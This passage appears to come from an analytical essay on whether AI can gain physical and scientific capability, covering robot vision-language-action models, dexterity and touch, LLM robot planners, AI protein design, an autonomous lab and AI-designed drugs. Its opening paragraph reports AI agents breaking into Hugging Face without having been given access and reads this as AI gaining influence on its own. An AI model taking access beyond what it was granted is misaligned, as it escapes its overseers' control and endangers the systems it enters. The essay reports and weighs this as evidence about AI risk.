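This break-in is the clearest example so far of AI gaining influence on its own. OpenAI supplied the computers and the original task, but nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face, and they got it without persuading or paying anyone. The break-in is also good evidence that a capable system can find and combine routes its makers did not intend, which was the least certain premise in the argument that an AI can act through people and machines. It is much weaker evidence about physical power, because the agents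 seem to have wanted information, which they could get from other computers. They had no obvious reason to hire anyone or move anything, and we don't know how far they would have got if they had tried.

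## Whether general AI models give robots physical skill

So far, an AI agent with a box to move has had to find a person to do it. A robot would not have to be paid or persuaded, so an AI that could control robots well would depend much less on people.

Kurzweil would expect general progress in AI to produce such a system, since he counts physical skill as part of intelligence. But even if we accept his definition, a model that improves at mathematics and conversation may not make robots better with their hands. If it does, robots should improve about as quickly as chatbots have. Otherwise, physical skill is a separate problem that needs its own data, and Moravec's paradox may last much longer.

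AI's intellectual and physical skills were still far apart in November 2026. In the month that Levent Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude, Google DeepMind released its best robot model so far, which folded a pair of trousers in 40 per cent of attempts, up from zero for the previous model.

### From a camera image to a movement

DeepMind's robot model is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Such a network usually starts as an ordinary model trained on pictures and text, so it can recognise a mug and interpret "put the mug on the shelf" before it has controlled an arm.

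*CLIFT* (2026) describes how one of these models controls the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. The model receives an image from each of two cameras in the robot's head, along with sensor readings of the arm and hand joint angles, the tilt of the torso and the height of the body. It uses these to compute target angles for the arms and hands, and a speed and direction for the legs, for the next 1.6 seconds. After the robot has made those movements, the model receives new images and computes the next 1.6 seconds of movement.

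A separate controller keeps the robot upright and turns the targets into commands for every joint, since a large network is usually too slow to catch a stumble. But a cup that slips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so if it slips early in a 1.6-second plan, the network won't detect the slip until the cup has landed. Some other systems replan several times a second, which takes more computing.

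Engineers also have to get movements out of a network that was built to produce words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided each part of a movement, such as how far to move the hand to the left, into 256 steps and treated the step numbers as words, so the model could write movements the same way it wrote sentences. Newer models often produce smooth movements directly. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, one of the successors that *HWAM* (2026) lists, has a second network that produces them by starting with random movements and correcting them in several passes.

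Most of these models learn movement by imitation. People operate the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. But small errors build up. If the hand is two centimetres too far left, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contained, so the next movement will probably be worse. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes an older remedy, in which the robot makes its own mistakes and an expert supplies the right movement from each position it reaches.

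### What carries over from words and pictures

RT-2 was an early test of whether general knowledge helps a robot. Its makers took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots in an office kitchen. RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials in situations those recordings did not cover, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which lacked the same web training. It could move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although the robot recordings had not taught it who she was.

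The RT-2 paper also reports that web training did not teach the robot any new movements. The model learned to recognize a picture of Taylor Swift from web data, and it learned how to move a can from recordings of robots. Web text about knots would not have helped it tie one if the recordings had never shown a robot doing so.

RT-2 therefore added movement to concepts that a model had already learned from text and pictures. This challenges Harnad's view that engineers could not build the symbol system first and connect a camera later. RT-2's makers worked in roughly that order, and the model's earlier knowledge helped it control the arm. Harnad could fairly reply that images paired with words had already grounded the original model, but that would mean grounding did not require an arm.

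Newer models seem to transfer skills as well as concepts. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes models for other firms' robots, says in *π0.7* (2026) that its model shows the first signs of recombining skills to solve new problems. The model operated kitchen appliances it had not seen before and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding recordings. It had presumably learned to fold from recordings of other robots and transferred the skill to this one.

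*Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes a robot that researchers taught to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they swapped the brush for a banana, the robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept the blocks in with it. Using a banana as a brush takes some sense of what brushes do and a slightly different movement. But we can't tell from one demonstration how often the robot would succeed.

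### New rooms and new bodies

Figure, a Californian company, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent.

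These robots are probably too unreliable for most households, because people who have to remake nearly half the beds may prefer to make them all themselves. Still, a 56 per cent success rate is impressive in homes the robots had never entered. The 9 per cent shows that general knowledge about beds was not enough.

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and compared it with an earlier model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) details the results DeepMind published for individual tasks.

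| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvement is large, and the order of the tasks makes sense because a toolbox lid moves in only one way on its hinge, while trousers can crumple in countless ways. Cloth also hides parts of itself as it folds, so the camera can't capture everything the model needs.

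One model can also control quite different bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that controls both Apollo 2, a humanoid with five-fingered hands, and a two-armed machine with simple grippers. A smaller version can learn to use a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This fits Kurzweil's view that physical skill is information that can move from one machine to another. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a mind's abilities depend on the particular body it learned in, though all of these robots have arms and the model has not had to control a radically different body.

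Gemini Robotics 2's success rates varied across hands and tasks. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent at screwing one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag 44 per cent of the time and sealed a plastic bag 40 per cent. With two-fingered grippers, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time at general picking and placing, and almost 90 per cent at putting parts precisely into place. The tasks were different, so we can't say that grippers are better, but extra fingers didn't guarantee more skill, and they gave the model more joints to control.

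### How much practice robots have had

Language models became fluent by training on enormous amounts of text, and robots have had no comparable supply of training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Reading that much at 238 words a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years. Physical Intelligence trained its first model, also from 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot practice, which is about 14 months without a break.

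Both figures have grown since then. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, which would take about 216,000 years to read. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, of movements recorded in the real world. The gap has narrowed but is still large. Reading the text would take about 19,000 times as long as the recorded movements last, down from about 80,000 times in the first comparison.

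The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot video contains far more raw information than an hour of text, though much of it is repetitive. A two-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had fewer than 9,000 waking hours, yet can handle an unfamiliar toy better than most robots, so a shortage of hours can't be the whole explanation. The child has sensitive skin and a brain shaped by evolution, and may learn more from each attempt.

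Companies can supplement their robot data with recordings of people. *HuGe* (2026) centres its training of humanoids on first-person recordings of people doing tasks, and adds robot data so the model can adapt to the robot's body. Such recordings are another form of borrowed embodiment. They are cheaper to make because they don't require a robot, and Figure's result suggests that they can help a great deal.

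Simulation is cheaper still, but works better for some skills than others. In Rogers's *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, Google DeepMind engineer Kanishka Rao says that a robot doing a backflip has to understand its own body, while a robot scrambling eggs has to understand the world. Engineers can simulate a backflip accurately because they know the weight and shape of every part of their robot. They don't have those measurements for every egg, and a half-cooked egg is much harder to simulate than a metal leg. This difference in how well skills can be simulated probably explains why robots that can do kung fu still struggle with laundry.

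Robots could also collect data while they work. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 hours in five days, and a million would match the 216,000 years in about three months. But companies won't buy a million robots until the robots are useful, which may first require that data. Data from a robot that sorts the same brackets all day will also improve the model very little after the first week.

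### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Rodney Brooks argues that the companies are collecting the wrong data. He thinks robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the person feels. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. People use them constantly to detect when an object starts to slip and to adjust their grip.

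He describes an experiment in which a person picks up a match and lights it, then tries again with their fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic. The second attempt takes about four times as long, with much fumbling, although the person can see just as well.

Brooks also doubts that robots will repeat the success of language models and become dexterous simply because engineers collect more video and train larger networks. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models all used kinds of data that engineers had spent decades learning to record and store, and nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch.

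The light bulb results fit Brooks's argument fairly well. Screwing in a bulb requires feeling whether the thread has caught, while unscrewing one mostly requires turning it. The grippers' success at putting parts precisely into place fits less well, since people usually rely on touch for that too. The tongs are also an awkward case for Brooks, because someone holding tongs can feel the pastry only indirectly, and the robot picked it up every time.

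The match experiment also supports Brooks less than he suggests, because the person with numb fingers did light the match, though slowly and clumsily. Brooks could reply that the person had practised for decades with working fingertips and knew what to aim for, while a robot that has never felt anything may not be able to learn the task at all. This is plausible for lighting matches but less so for making beds, where a slow and clumsy robot might still be useful.

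If Brooks is right, the obstacle is temporary. Engineers can put touch sensors in robot hands, and people can wear gloves that record pressure while they work. Collecting enough of this data would take time, and nobody knows how much is enough.

### Language models in charge of a robot

Besides dexterity, a robot needs the ability to decide where to go and what to pick up, which looks much more like the work that language models already do. In October 2025, Andon Labs tested this decision-making separately with Butter-Bench, in which a language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner around an office and tries to deliver butter.

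The robot had no arms, and ordinary software handled the details of driving. The model received camera images and issued commands such as moving forward, turning or going to a point on the map. It had to find the right package, detect when the person who had asked for the butter had left, and wait until the person had taken it. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks on average. People who operated the same robot averaged 95 per cent, and lost points mainly because they didn't always wait for confirmation that someone had taken the butter.

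This gap arose because the models had trouble working out where things were and what was going on around them. Clumsy movement does not explain it, and neither does the robot's body, since the people used the same wheels and camera. A version of Gemini that Google had adapted for robots scored 27 per cent, below the general model, so the adaptation evidently did not make up for using a less capable model.

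All of these models are more than a year old, and their successors are probably better at the task. But models still did much worse than people at spatial puzzles in mid-2026, so I doubt the gap has closed completely.

Robot companies now often use two models together. In DeepMind's system, a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches the room, breaks a job into steps and tracks which are finished, while the vision-language-action model makes the movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says the planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. Parada reports that it can handle jobs lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. Progress in chatbots should benefit robot planning quite directly, because the planner is a language model that also takes in images and video.

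One example is a DeepMind safety test of how well models resist commands that disguise something dangerous as an ordinary request. According to 智东西, the robot planner resisted 82 per cent of them, and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, resisted 99.5 per cent. Recognising a disguised request depends on understanding language, so it is not surprising that a better general model does well. The test did not measure physical skills such as folding trousers.

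Several minutes is also short for a working robot. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* ranks robots on a scale from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where the robot can work anywhere. The best current models reach level 3. They can follow spoken or written instructions through several steps, but a person has to be available to step in. At level 4, a robot would do long jobs with nobody on site. The survey found no evidence that any robot does this reliably across a broad range of work.

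### Language models as robot engineers

A language model might also help robots without controlling them, by doing some of the engineering. Anthropic tested a modest form of this in Project Fetch, which it described in November 2025. Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

The teams started by driving the robot dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and laser scanner, write a program for steering it, and finally make the dog find and fetch a ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, for which there is a lot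 of conflicting advice online. Only that team came close to making the dog fetch the ball on its own, but it ran out of time.

The team with Claude nearly caused an accident when it told its robot dog to go forward at one metre per second for five seconds without checking the distance to the other team's table. The table was within five metres, and somebody had to stop the dog.

With only four people on each team, luck or differences in skill could explain some of the result. Anthropic also measured only how much Claude helped beginners, and experts might have gained less. But the experiment shows a way for knowledge learned from text to become physical ability. Claude could help without any feel for how the robot dog moved, because it was helping people write software.

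DeepMind has used a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to train its robots. According to 智东西, the model builds a simulated copy of a real scene from images and generates thousands of practice runs in it. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots.

This may turn out to be the most important way for general intelligence to carry over to physical skill. RT-2 suggested that knowledge about the world doesn't by itself give a robot new movements. A model that can design the training might produce them anyway, as a coach can improve a gymnast without being able to do a somersault. Real robots would still have to try out the model's ideas, which takes time, but the model could make each attempt more useful. This makes Kurzweil's claim that intelligence will create its own body seem a little less fanciful, although Argon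 works with robots and laboratories that people provide.

### Demonstrations and paid work

A success rate that looks excellent in a demonstration can be too low for a factory. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Apollo 2 on production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot successfully picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them in the right containers 96 per cent of the time.

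If each bracket is a separate attempt and a car needs ten of them, the chance of getting all ten right is about 66 per cent. A person would have to fix something on about one car in three. Whether this matters depends on how long each repair takes, whether the robot detects its own mistakes and how fast it works. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not say how many attempts the robot made, how long the test lasted or how fast the line was running. Gasgoo describes the project as a proof of concept, so the robots have not taken over the job.

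Humanoid robots have done some useful factory work. Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, reports that Figure's robots helped to assemble 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Their part in the assembly was small. By Figure's own account, they loaded about 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or three per car. The company aimed for them to position more than 99 per cent of the parts correctly. Agility, another American company, has placed its humanoids with Toyota and the online retailer Mercado Libre.

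Few humanoid robots have been sold so far. Unitree sold the most in 2025, with more than 5,500, which Campbell describes as over a quarter of the world market. That would put the total at around 20,000. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms or other machines that repeat programmed movements. Some humanoids are also sold for research rather than factory work, such as Unitree's H2 with a new NVIDIA chip, which is for research institutions.

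Boston Dynamics was reportedly building only four of its Atlas humanoids a month in May 2026, but it told investors that month that it planned to make 30,000 by 2028 (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). It intends 25,000 of these for factories run by its owner, Hyundai, and its sister company, Kia, so most of the demand would come from its own corporate group. Experts estimate that an Atlas currently costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build.

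Investors are also paying for expected progress more than for present sales. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October. That valuation is not evidence that the company's robots already do work worth $20 billion.

Many robots also rely on people out of sight. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, and said its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried one, a person controlled it throughout. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

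Remote operation lets a company sell a useful robot before the software is ready, and each chore provides another recording for training. But it doesn't save any labour if each robot needs its own operator, and customers care who is looking through the cameras in their kitchen. From a video alone, a viewer usually can't tell whether a person or a program is controlling the robot, or whether somebody has sped up the footage.

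Safety also limits where humanoids can work. A full-size robot that walks on two legs can fall over, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away. DeepMind reports that its latest model is better at avoiding people, but a robot that people should keep away from would be of limited use in the home.

### The brain, the hand or the data

Some people in the industry are confident that software is the main obstacle. In International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026), Gao Yang, co-founder of the robotics company Spirit AI, calls the brain the weakest link. He says his robots already succeed at simple tasks in tidy, structured living rooms 90 per cent of the time, and he expects a breakthrough by the middle of 2027. Gao has an incentive to believe this because he sells robot brains, but Yudkowsky and Soares reached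 much the same view for different reasons.

We can test whether a robot's body limits its skill by letting a person control it, as in Beomni's early demonstrations. If the robot is still slow and clumsy, part of the cause is its body or the equipment that connects the person to it.

Butter-Bench is a clear case of the first kind, and the trouser-folding task most likely is too. Robots usually learn such tasks from recordings of people operating them, so someone had probably already used the same robot hands to fold trousers. If so, the model's failures in 60 per cent of attempts come mostly from what it has not learned.

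NEO, by contrast, was controlled by a person and still took five minutes to load three items. The headset and controllers may have caused part of the delay, but a faster mind would not have helped much. Hands are therefore a serious limit on speed, and probably a more serious one on jobs that depend on touch, such as threading a needle.

It is harder to separate the limits of the model from the limits of the data. A model that learned as efficiently as a toddler could manage with existing data, while a less efficient one can compensate with more recordings. Physical Intelligence and Figure are mostly betting on more recordings, and DeepMind is also betting that general models will make better use of them. Both approaches have produced large improvements within a year, so it would be rash to assume that either is close to its limit.

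For ordinary chores, then, the main obstacle seems to be the robot's brain, as Kurzweil would expect, and mainly its lack of physical skill. Language models already give robots a good deal of knowledge about what to do, but they supply much less of this skill, which still has to come from practice or from recordings of people.

How soon this changes is very uncertain. Wang Xingxing, the head of Unitree, told Campbell that a breakthrough could be anywhere from two to ten years away. He would count it as a breakthrough if a robot could carry out 80 per cent of spoken requests in a mostly unfamiliar place. Figure's 56 per cent covers only a few kinds of chore that the company chose in advance, whereas Wang's robot would have to cope with whatever people asked.

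AI agents may be able to use robots without a further breakthrough. Lukas Petersson joked that there was no API for a coffee maker, but Physical Intelligence began offering an API for robots in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A customer uploads recordings, the company adapts a model to the customer's robot, and the model then controls the robot over the internet. In principle, the customer's AI agent could send the instructions. A person would still have to buy the robot, record the examples and pick the robot up if it fell.

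## How far experiments limit what AI can discover

An AI can get a hired technician or a laboratory robot to run an experiment, but neither can make cells grow faster. Even an AI with plenty of help might therefore make discoveries only as fast as its experiments allow. But it might also need far fewer experiments than people do. Kelly had to rely mostly on imagined cases when he attacked thinkism, but AI has since done enough research to test some of his claims.

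### Faster thinking and fewer experiments

Suppose thinking takes 70 per cent of a project's time and experiments take the other 30 per cent. An AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the thinking to 7 per cent of the original time, so the project takes 37 per cent as long and finishes 2.7 times faster. If the AI thinks instantly, the experiments still take 30 per cent of the original time, so the project finishes only 3.3 times faster.

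If thinking takes a share T of a project's time and becomes *a* times faster, and experiments take a share E and become *b* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (T/*a* + E/*b*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors.

Better thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed. If the AI thinks instantly and runs half as many experiments, the project takes 15 per cent of its original time, making it 6.7 times faster.

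Running experiments in parallel can help even more. Suppose the 30 per cent consists of six equally long experiments, run one after another. If none depends on another's result, a big enough laboratory can run all six at once. They then take 5 per cent of the original time, and the project finishes 20 times faster. Cutting the six experiments to three would then save money but no time. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, however, extra laboratories can't speed up the sequence.

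This arithmetic doesn't account for the many projects that fail. An AI that picked projects twice as likely to succeed would make discoveries twice as often, even if each project took as long as before.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Protein structure prediction is probably the best example of AI replacing experiments. Biologists traditionally measure the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, which can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had measured roughly 190,000 structures in over sixty years. Biologists now often look up a shape they would once have had to measure.

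AlphaFold could do this because it learned from those sixty years of measured structures, and from huge catalogues of natural protein sequences. The sequences help because two places in a chain that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. So the program made many new experiments unnecessary, but only experiments of a kind that people had already done many thousands of times.

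A recent comparison suggests that general reasoning can't easily replace this kind of training. In *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, Faisal (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's best internal model on predicting complete protein structures from sequences alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right, the model averaged 0.38. ESMFold2, a program built for the task, averaged 0.93. OpenAI had solved the famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations two months earlier, so weak reasoning probably doesn't explain the low score.

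### Designing proteins that stick

Designing a protein that does not exist in nature is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes an attempt to design small proteins that stick, or bind, to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking it.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), for one target the model first proposed ways a new protein might fit together with it, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, chose amino acids that should fold into each shape. Two other models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered out the less promising candidates. The company Onava then made and tested 322 of the designs.

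Of these, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one.

The specialised program RFdiffusion had already reached 19 per cent in 2023. Its makers described this as roughly a hundredfold improvement on their previous method, which implies an earlier rate of about 0.2 per cent, or less than one success in 322 designs on average. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) reports that a newer specialised model reached between 36 and 88 per cent for small binding proteins. These comparisons are rough because some targets are much easier than others, but they suggest that GPT-6.2 did far better than the older methods and worse than the best current ones, even though it used specialised models for part of the work.

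All 322 designs had passed the computer filters, but about nine in ten failed in Onava's tests. The tests were necessary because nobody knew beforehand which 35 would work.

Another set of experiments shows more clearly what the filters miss. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave two Claude models the names of 16 target proteins and a guide of about 16,000 words. In sessions lasting one or two days, Claude chose where on each protein the designs should bind, installed and ran specialised design programs, and picked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested them. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound.

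Claude's first choice for each target worked 49 per cent of the time, so its ranking was informative. However, the computer scores were poor predictors of which targets would go badly. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it, although they had scored nearly as well as the designs for another protein, VEGF-A, of which 54 out of 90 worked. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that laboratory tests remain the only way to tell which targets have succeeded.

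Anthropic's results also give a rough idea of how much extra computing helps. One Claude model worked on 13 of the targets twice, once in a session that covered all of its targets and once in a separate session for each. The separate sessions had 2.8 times as much computing per target, and the number of successful designs rose by 38 per cent, from 104 to 143 out of 390, though working on one target at a time may account for some of the gain.

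Better design has greatly reduced the number of tests needed. If each design had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of working, a laboratory would have to test about 1,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 10.9 per cent, it would need only 26. The chances aren't fully independent, since every design can fail against the same target, as with MBP. Even so, testing fewer designs saves a lot of money and materials. It saves much less time, because laboratories can test many designs at once and must still make each one before testing it.

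Binding is also only the first thing a drug has to do. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity, and Anthropic did not test whether its proteins had any useful effect. Testing for these will take further experiments, some much slower.

### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

An AI can also use the results of each round of experiments to choose the next. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, to a Ginkgo Bioworks robotic laboratory in Boston.

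GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. In this method, technicians break bacteria open and add DNA for the protein they want, along with sugars, salts and other ingredients. The machinery from the dead cells then makes the protein. The ingredients affect one another in complicated ways, so the best recipe is hard to guess.

GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, and robots mixed them in plastic plates with 384 wells. The test protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much each well contained. Software sent the measurements back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch.

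The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal", according to Scientific American.

The robots saved time by running reactions in parallel. Each reaction usually ran for 20 hours, so running 36,000 of them one after another would have taken 82 years. OpenAI says automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

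The chemistry could have gone much faster. GPT-5 worked in six rounds, which would have needed only five days of reaction time if all the reactions in each round had run at once. Limited equipment, preparation and repairs must account for most of the six months the work took. Engineers can improve all of these, and the last three rounds took only two months.

People still did a good deal by hand. They prepared the chemicals and loaded and unloaded the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures the robots followed, and when the robots dispensed some liquids unevenly, the staff tested the solutions and changed them. They also bought many of the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The $422 figure comes from their manual retests of the best recipes in small tubes.

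The cheapest recipe made about ten times as much protein per litre in a tube as in one of the tiny wells, probably because more oxygen reached the liquid. A simulation of the chemistry that ignored the container could have been badly wrong.

We can't give GPT-5 all the credit for the saving. Before the fourth round, people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply after these changes, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. But GPT-5 had already suggested several of the cheap ingredients in that paper before seeing it, which is some evidence that wide reading can replace a few experiments.

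Judging recipes in advance was less successful. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scores were meaningful, since some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. The recipes may also suit the test protein better than other proteins. When the researchers used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, they detected only nine.

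### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Experiments on people take much longer than 20 hours. Companies usually test a new drug in three stages. Phase 1 checks its safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in many more patients.

In 2020, Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon announced that AI had helped them find the drug DSP-1181 in less than a year, when such work usually took about four and a half. The drug was discontinued in 2022 (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Even if it had worked, patients would not have got it much sooner. If trials and approval took another eight years, cutting the early research from four and a half years to one would shorten the whole process from twelve and a half years to nine, making it about 1.4 times faster.

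As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and the molecule to use against it.

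*Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that rentosertib improved lung function by 98.4 millilitres in a trial with 71 patients. The trial lasted 12 weeks, which *First AI-Designed Drug Shows Real Results in Human Trial* (Intelligibberish, 2026) notes is short for a chronic disease. Insilico first gave the drug to people in late 2021. It announced the phase 3 trial in July 2026, according to *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Chung, 2026). The drug spent nearly five years in human testing before reaching this last stage.

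Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, has got further. Its phase 3 trials involved nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* reports that more than half of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin by week 16. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

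Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug is debatable, because its designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind as well as on machine learning. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) stated in April that no fully AI-designed drug had made it through phase 3, although Takeda had announced good results for zasocitinib the previous December.

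Takeda began those trials in late 2023, so it took about two years to get a result that was visible on each patient's skin within 16 weeks. Much of the remaining time was probably spent finding patients and running the trials, which fall under the human constraints on Amodei's list of things that limit intelligence. Better organisation could shorten that part considerably, but it would help less with a disease that worsens over years.

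It is too early to say whether AI picks better drugs. An analysis cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) counted 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. Many of the trials are still running, so these counts can't be read as success rates. The success rate may matter more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the share that succeed from one in ten to two in ten, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if no trial became shorter.

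### When a computer can check the answer

Research in mathematics may not have to wait for experiments. A computer could check every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the work could go as fast as Levent Alpöge and Claude could think and their computers could run. Much of programming is similar, because a computer can run a program and test whether it works.

Automatic checking also helps AI learn. A model can attempt a huge number of problems, find out immediately which answers are right, and adjust. Smith and colleagues think their experiments produced enough data to train a model this way, but the almost 150,000 measurements took six months. A computer can check that many short programs far more quickly. Slow experiments therefore delay AI's discoveries and also give it less practice. This may be one reason AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in biology.

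The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* is only partly right to group physics with mathematics as a field where computation alone can verify ideas. Computation can verify a physicist's calculations, but not a theory about which particles exist, as Kelly's example of the collider shows. A computer can check what follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, but someone has to measure real water to find out how well the equations describe it.

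Protein design is somewhere in between, because a computer can check a design quickly but not reliably. In an earlier article on protein models, OpenAI wrote that such tests are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. But the checks can improve as laboratories publish more results. Anthropic released its failed designs along with its successful ones, so programmers can use the 90 failed designs for MBP to build better filters. Each experiment may then make some later ones unnecessary, as the measured structures used to train AlphaFold did.

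### How Kelly's prediction has fared

Kelly was right that an AI would still have to build things and watch many of them fail. Most of GPT-6.2's proteins did not bind, and GPT-5 needed thousands of recipes to cut the cost of one protein. His point about calendar time has also held up well in medicine. AI's help in designing rentosertib and zasocitinib did not let either drug skip a stage of testing.

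Kelly underestimated how much an AI could learn from old experiments. AlphaFold learned from measured examples what folded proteins look like, and it can usually predict a new protein's structure in minutes, at least if the protein is similar enough to those it learned from. It doesn't simulate the folding process, so his point that complete simulations are slow doesn't apply. Kelly also gave too little weight to fields such as mathematics, which need no experiments.

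His boldest prediction, that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, is harder to judge. None of the systems in these experiments was smarter than people at everything, and nobody has yet tested such an AI on problems like explaining ageing or designing a fusion reactor. The Boston laboratory suggests that such an AI might save plenty of time before the speed of chemistry limited it, though it would still have to wait 20 hours for the first plate.

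## How much of the economy, and of AI's own upkeep, needs physical work

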